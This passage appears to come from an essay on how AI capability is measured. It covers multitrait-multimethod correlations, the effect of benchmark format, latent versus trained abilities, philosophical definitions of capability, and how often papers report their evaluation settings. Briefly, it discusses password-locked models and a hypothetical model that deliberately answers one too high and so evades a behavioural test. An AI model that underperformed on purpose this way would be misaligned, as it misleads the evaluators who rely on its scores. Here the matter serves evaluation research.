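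Tests of the same trait by different methods should also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits by the same method. The English tests fail this requirement, since arithmetic in English has a correlation of 0.75 with geography in English but only 0.45 with arithmetic in Portuguese. This is probably because both English tests largely measure how much English a child knows. The two Portuguese tests have a correlation of only 0.30, so they distinguish arithmetic from geography better.

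The design can't detect a loss that affects all subjects in the same proportion, which matters for any comparison with Homestake. If the English wording halved every child's marks, the children would keep the same order, and the English and Portuguese arithmetic tests could still correlate almost perfectly. The matrix would look excellent despite the error. Correlations reveal a method's effect only when it is larger for some children than for others, whereas comparing the scores themselves would expose the shared loss.

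Researchers have applied the design to language models, at first mainly with personality questionnaires. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two standard questionnaires that measure the same five traits. But two questionnaires are similar methods and may share faults. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also compared two questionnaires, and added human ratings of 2,500 responses that the models gave to practical prompts. The models' self-descriptions did not match their behaviour well.

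Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the design to ability and safety tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure. They then set aside eight that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to the format of the answer. If the benchmarks were grouped correctly, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not.

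The researchers also looked at benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), which score answers in different ways. They estimated how strongly a shared subject and a shared answer format each predicted that two benchmarks would rank the models alike. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for subject. When they reduced format to whether another AI model judges the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared. The English tests in the invented matrix show the same pattern.

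The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is simply bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

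Desai and colleagues have weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge tests measure the same thing. A model that is better in general tends to do better on both, which would produce a high correlation even if the two abilities were distinct. They acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. They also had to work with existing benchmarks, which don't pair every subject with every format.

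Their tests used single questions, so they don't bear directly on the dispute about harnesses. To apply the design to that dispute, testers could measure two abilities, such as learning games and repairing software, in thirty models, using both a minimal harness and each provider's own. If the minimal-harness scores for the two abilities correlated more strongly with each other than with the provider-harness scores for the same ability, the minimal harness would probably be measuring something specific to that setup, such as how well a model keeps notes.

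### Revealing an ability or creating one

Further training can give a model an ability it did not have, whereas a detector has no effect on how many neutrinos the Sun makes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes two low scores from the same project that needed different explanations.

The first was on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Further training had improved a model on nearly every other benchmark, but its BBH score almost halved, from about 47 to 25.14. The researchers read its responses and found that it often answered correctly and then kept writing. The training had ignored the marker that ends a reply, so the model had not learned to stop. When they repeated the training on the same data with the marker included, the score rose to 66.44, so the model's reasoning had apparently improved even when its score fell.

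The second low score was on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model solved none of the 2026 problems in 128 attempts at each. Li and colleagues identified the combinations of steps that were hardest for it, such as counting while keeping track of several constraints, and trained it on examples that used them. It then solved 26.67 per cent of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 128 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 12 per cent of the time.

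What a model was doing before its score was repaired is better evidence of whether an ability was hidden or new than the method of repair. On BBH the model was already writing the right answers, while on AIME nobody had seen it write one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. But the method of repair can mislead. Li and colleagues repaired the BBH score with training, although scoring only the first answer might have recovered much of it without training. The AIME examples, in turn, may have strengthened steps the model could already perform separately.

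### What it means to have a capability

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what a model can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a test of whether a model understands that people can hold mistaken beliefs. A model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required form, yet still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. The distinction allows for an undercount, but it doesn't specify what would make a claim of hidden competence true.

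Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to supply this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think most people in the field work with a simple definition, on which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. The conditions include the prompt and the software around the model. On this definition, Astra could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, since it did so reliably through the Provider Adapter.

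A model can be reliably right by coincidence. If someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will answer 57, but it hasn't added anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow an idea that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century, that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted this definition.

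"Trying" here means that doing the task is the best explanation of the model's output, and doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the answer changes when something relevant does, such as 23 becoming 24, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. A tester discards the outputs that fail this test and counts successes among the rest.

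The account fits several earlier cases. Chen and colleagues renamed the files and functions in SWE-bench projects, which should be irrelevant to repairing a fault. The lower scores that followed suggest that some earlier successes depended on recognising the project. On this account, a password-locked model has its planted ability because it succeeds in at least one set of conditions, when the password is in the prompt.

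Harding and Sharadin also argue that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions that suit it best, provided that the model is still trying to do the task. They compare this with testing different species, where the same procedure may hinder one more than another. For ARC-AGI-3, this supports comparing models through the Provider Adapter. Their view also gives one answer to whether memory belongs to the source or the path, since they identify a model with its parameters and architecture and treat everything else as a condition of the test unless every evaluation keeps it fixed.

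The behavioural test is easy to fool, however. A model that adds two numbers correctly and then deliberately gives an answer one too high would pass both parts, because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. It would therefore count as trying and failing. "Adds and then increases the result by one" is a better explanation, but a tester has to think of it. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle what a model is doing, and that testers may need to look at its internal states. They also note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves testers almost nothing to vary in the second part of the test.

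Harding and Sharadin also concede a harder counterexample. Suppose training has worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Philosophers raised similar cases about people in the 1960s. One remedy is to require that some action practically available to the model could bring about the result. For a person this looks circular, since an available action seems to be one the person is able to perform. Harding and Sharadin avoid this circularity for language models by measuring availability as the probability that the model produces text of the right kind. That probability depends on the prompt, so the tester still has to choose the test conditions.

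Their definition also makes it much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A tester can establish an ability by finding one suitable set of conditions, but would have to try every set to rule it out. As with the best score, a test can raise the lower bound on what a model can do but can't show that the model can do no more.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, reject the search for one favourable set of conditions. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Engineers measure fragility by finding how much force breaks the glass, and a count of how many glasses broke during one party would be a poor substitute. To measure arithmetic in the same way, a tester would first propose what makes a sum hard, such as the number of digits. They would then vary it and plot the chance of success:

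chance of success = p(success | features of the task and situation, properties of the model)

The result is a curve, which might show that a model adds five-digit numbers almost perfectly, twelve-digit numbers correctly half the time and twenty-digit numbers rarely. Voudouris and colleagues compare an ordinary benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea with a set of odd indicators, such as a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five out of eight respond, the tea has a temperature of "62.5 per cent". Hotter tea would raise the figure, but so could a different set of indicators.

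This fits the token-budget results well, since those scores had no single value until the tester fixed a budget. But it requires knowing which features matter, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that no mature theory identifies them for AI. On ARC-AGI-3, a tester could have plotted scores against the difficulty of the games without varying whether the harness kept the model's reasoning, and every score would have been too low.

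### Capability under stated conditions

A more modest reply is to give up the idea of capability in general. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Once testers specify the harness, the budget and the permitted elicitation, capability has a definite value, apart from chance variation. Under this definition, Astra's 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are both correct, because they were measured under different protocols. Chollet's rule for acceptable harnesses specifies part of such a protocol.

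One task can then give several measures of a model's capability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, on tasks that depend on getting earlier steps right. It defines three success rates for each task: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps supplied, and with false answers supplied. A model that does badly without help but well when given correct answers probably has trouble with the earlier steps.

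If physicists had defined the Sun's neutrino output as whatever a chlorine tank records, Davis would have measured it correctly and there would have been no solar neutrino problem. They kept looking because they wanted to know about the Sun. Similarly, someone who defines a model's ability as its score under one protocol cannot call that score an undercount, and has no reason to test the model another way.

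The definition also doesn't cover what happens outside the protocol. A company's customers will use a model with their own tools and budgets, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack won't stop at the tester's token limit. Testers can partly make up for this by reporting results under several protocols, chosen to match the ways people are likely to use the model. They still have to justify extending those results to a protocol they haven't tried.

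### How often researchers state the conditions

Even the modest reply works only if researchers state the conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked how often they do. They searched for academic papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated named models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model extracted the details from each abstract, and from the full text of 4,766 papers where it was available in a readable form. The share of full-text papers that gave each detail varied widely:

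| Detail | Share of the papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of testing | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

The last figure is 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.60 per cent of papers from 2023 to 3.00 per cent of those from 2026, and none of the 705 education papers qualified. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts contained conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models the researchers had tested.

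An unreported setting isn't necessarily a bad one. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they can't tell which results would change in a new test. But without the settings, a reader can't tell which channel produced a score. Similarly, a detector's capture rate of 2.56 neutrinos per second for every 10^36 atoms is hard to interpret without knowing that the atoms were chlorine.

To illustrate how much settings might matter, they start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning or tools. Multiplying the effects leaves 12.3 per cent of the original score, or 9.9 per cent of tasks solved. This is a poor estimate of the effect of settings alone, because only three of the nine effects were measured on the benchmark, and each of those three also includes a switch to an older model. Multiplying the effects also assumes that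 they are independent, but a good harness may compensate for a missing tool.

Missing details affected the audit itself. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in each paper lagged behind the best available at the time of testing. They used an Epoch AI index on which GPT-5 scores 150 and the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points. When a paper had no test date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median lag of 10.45 points. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52.
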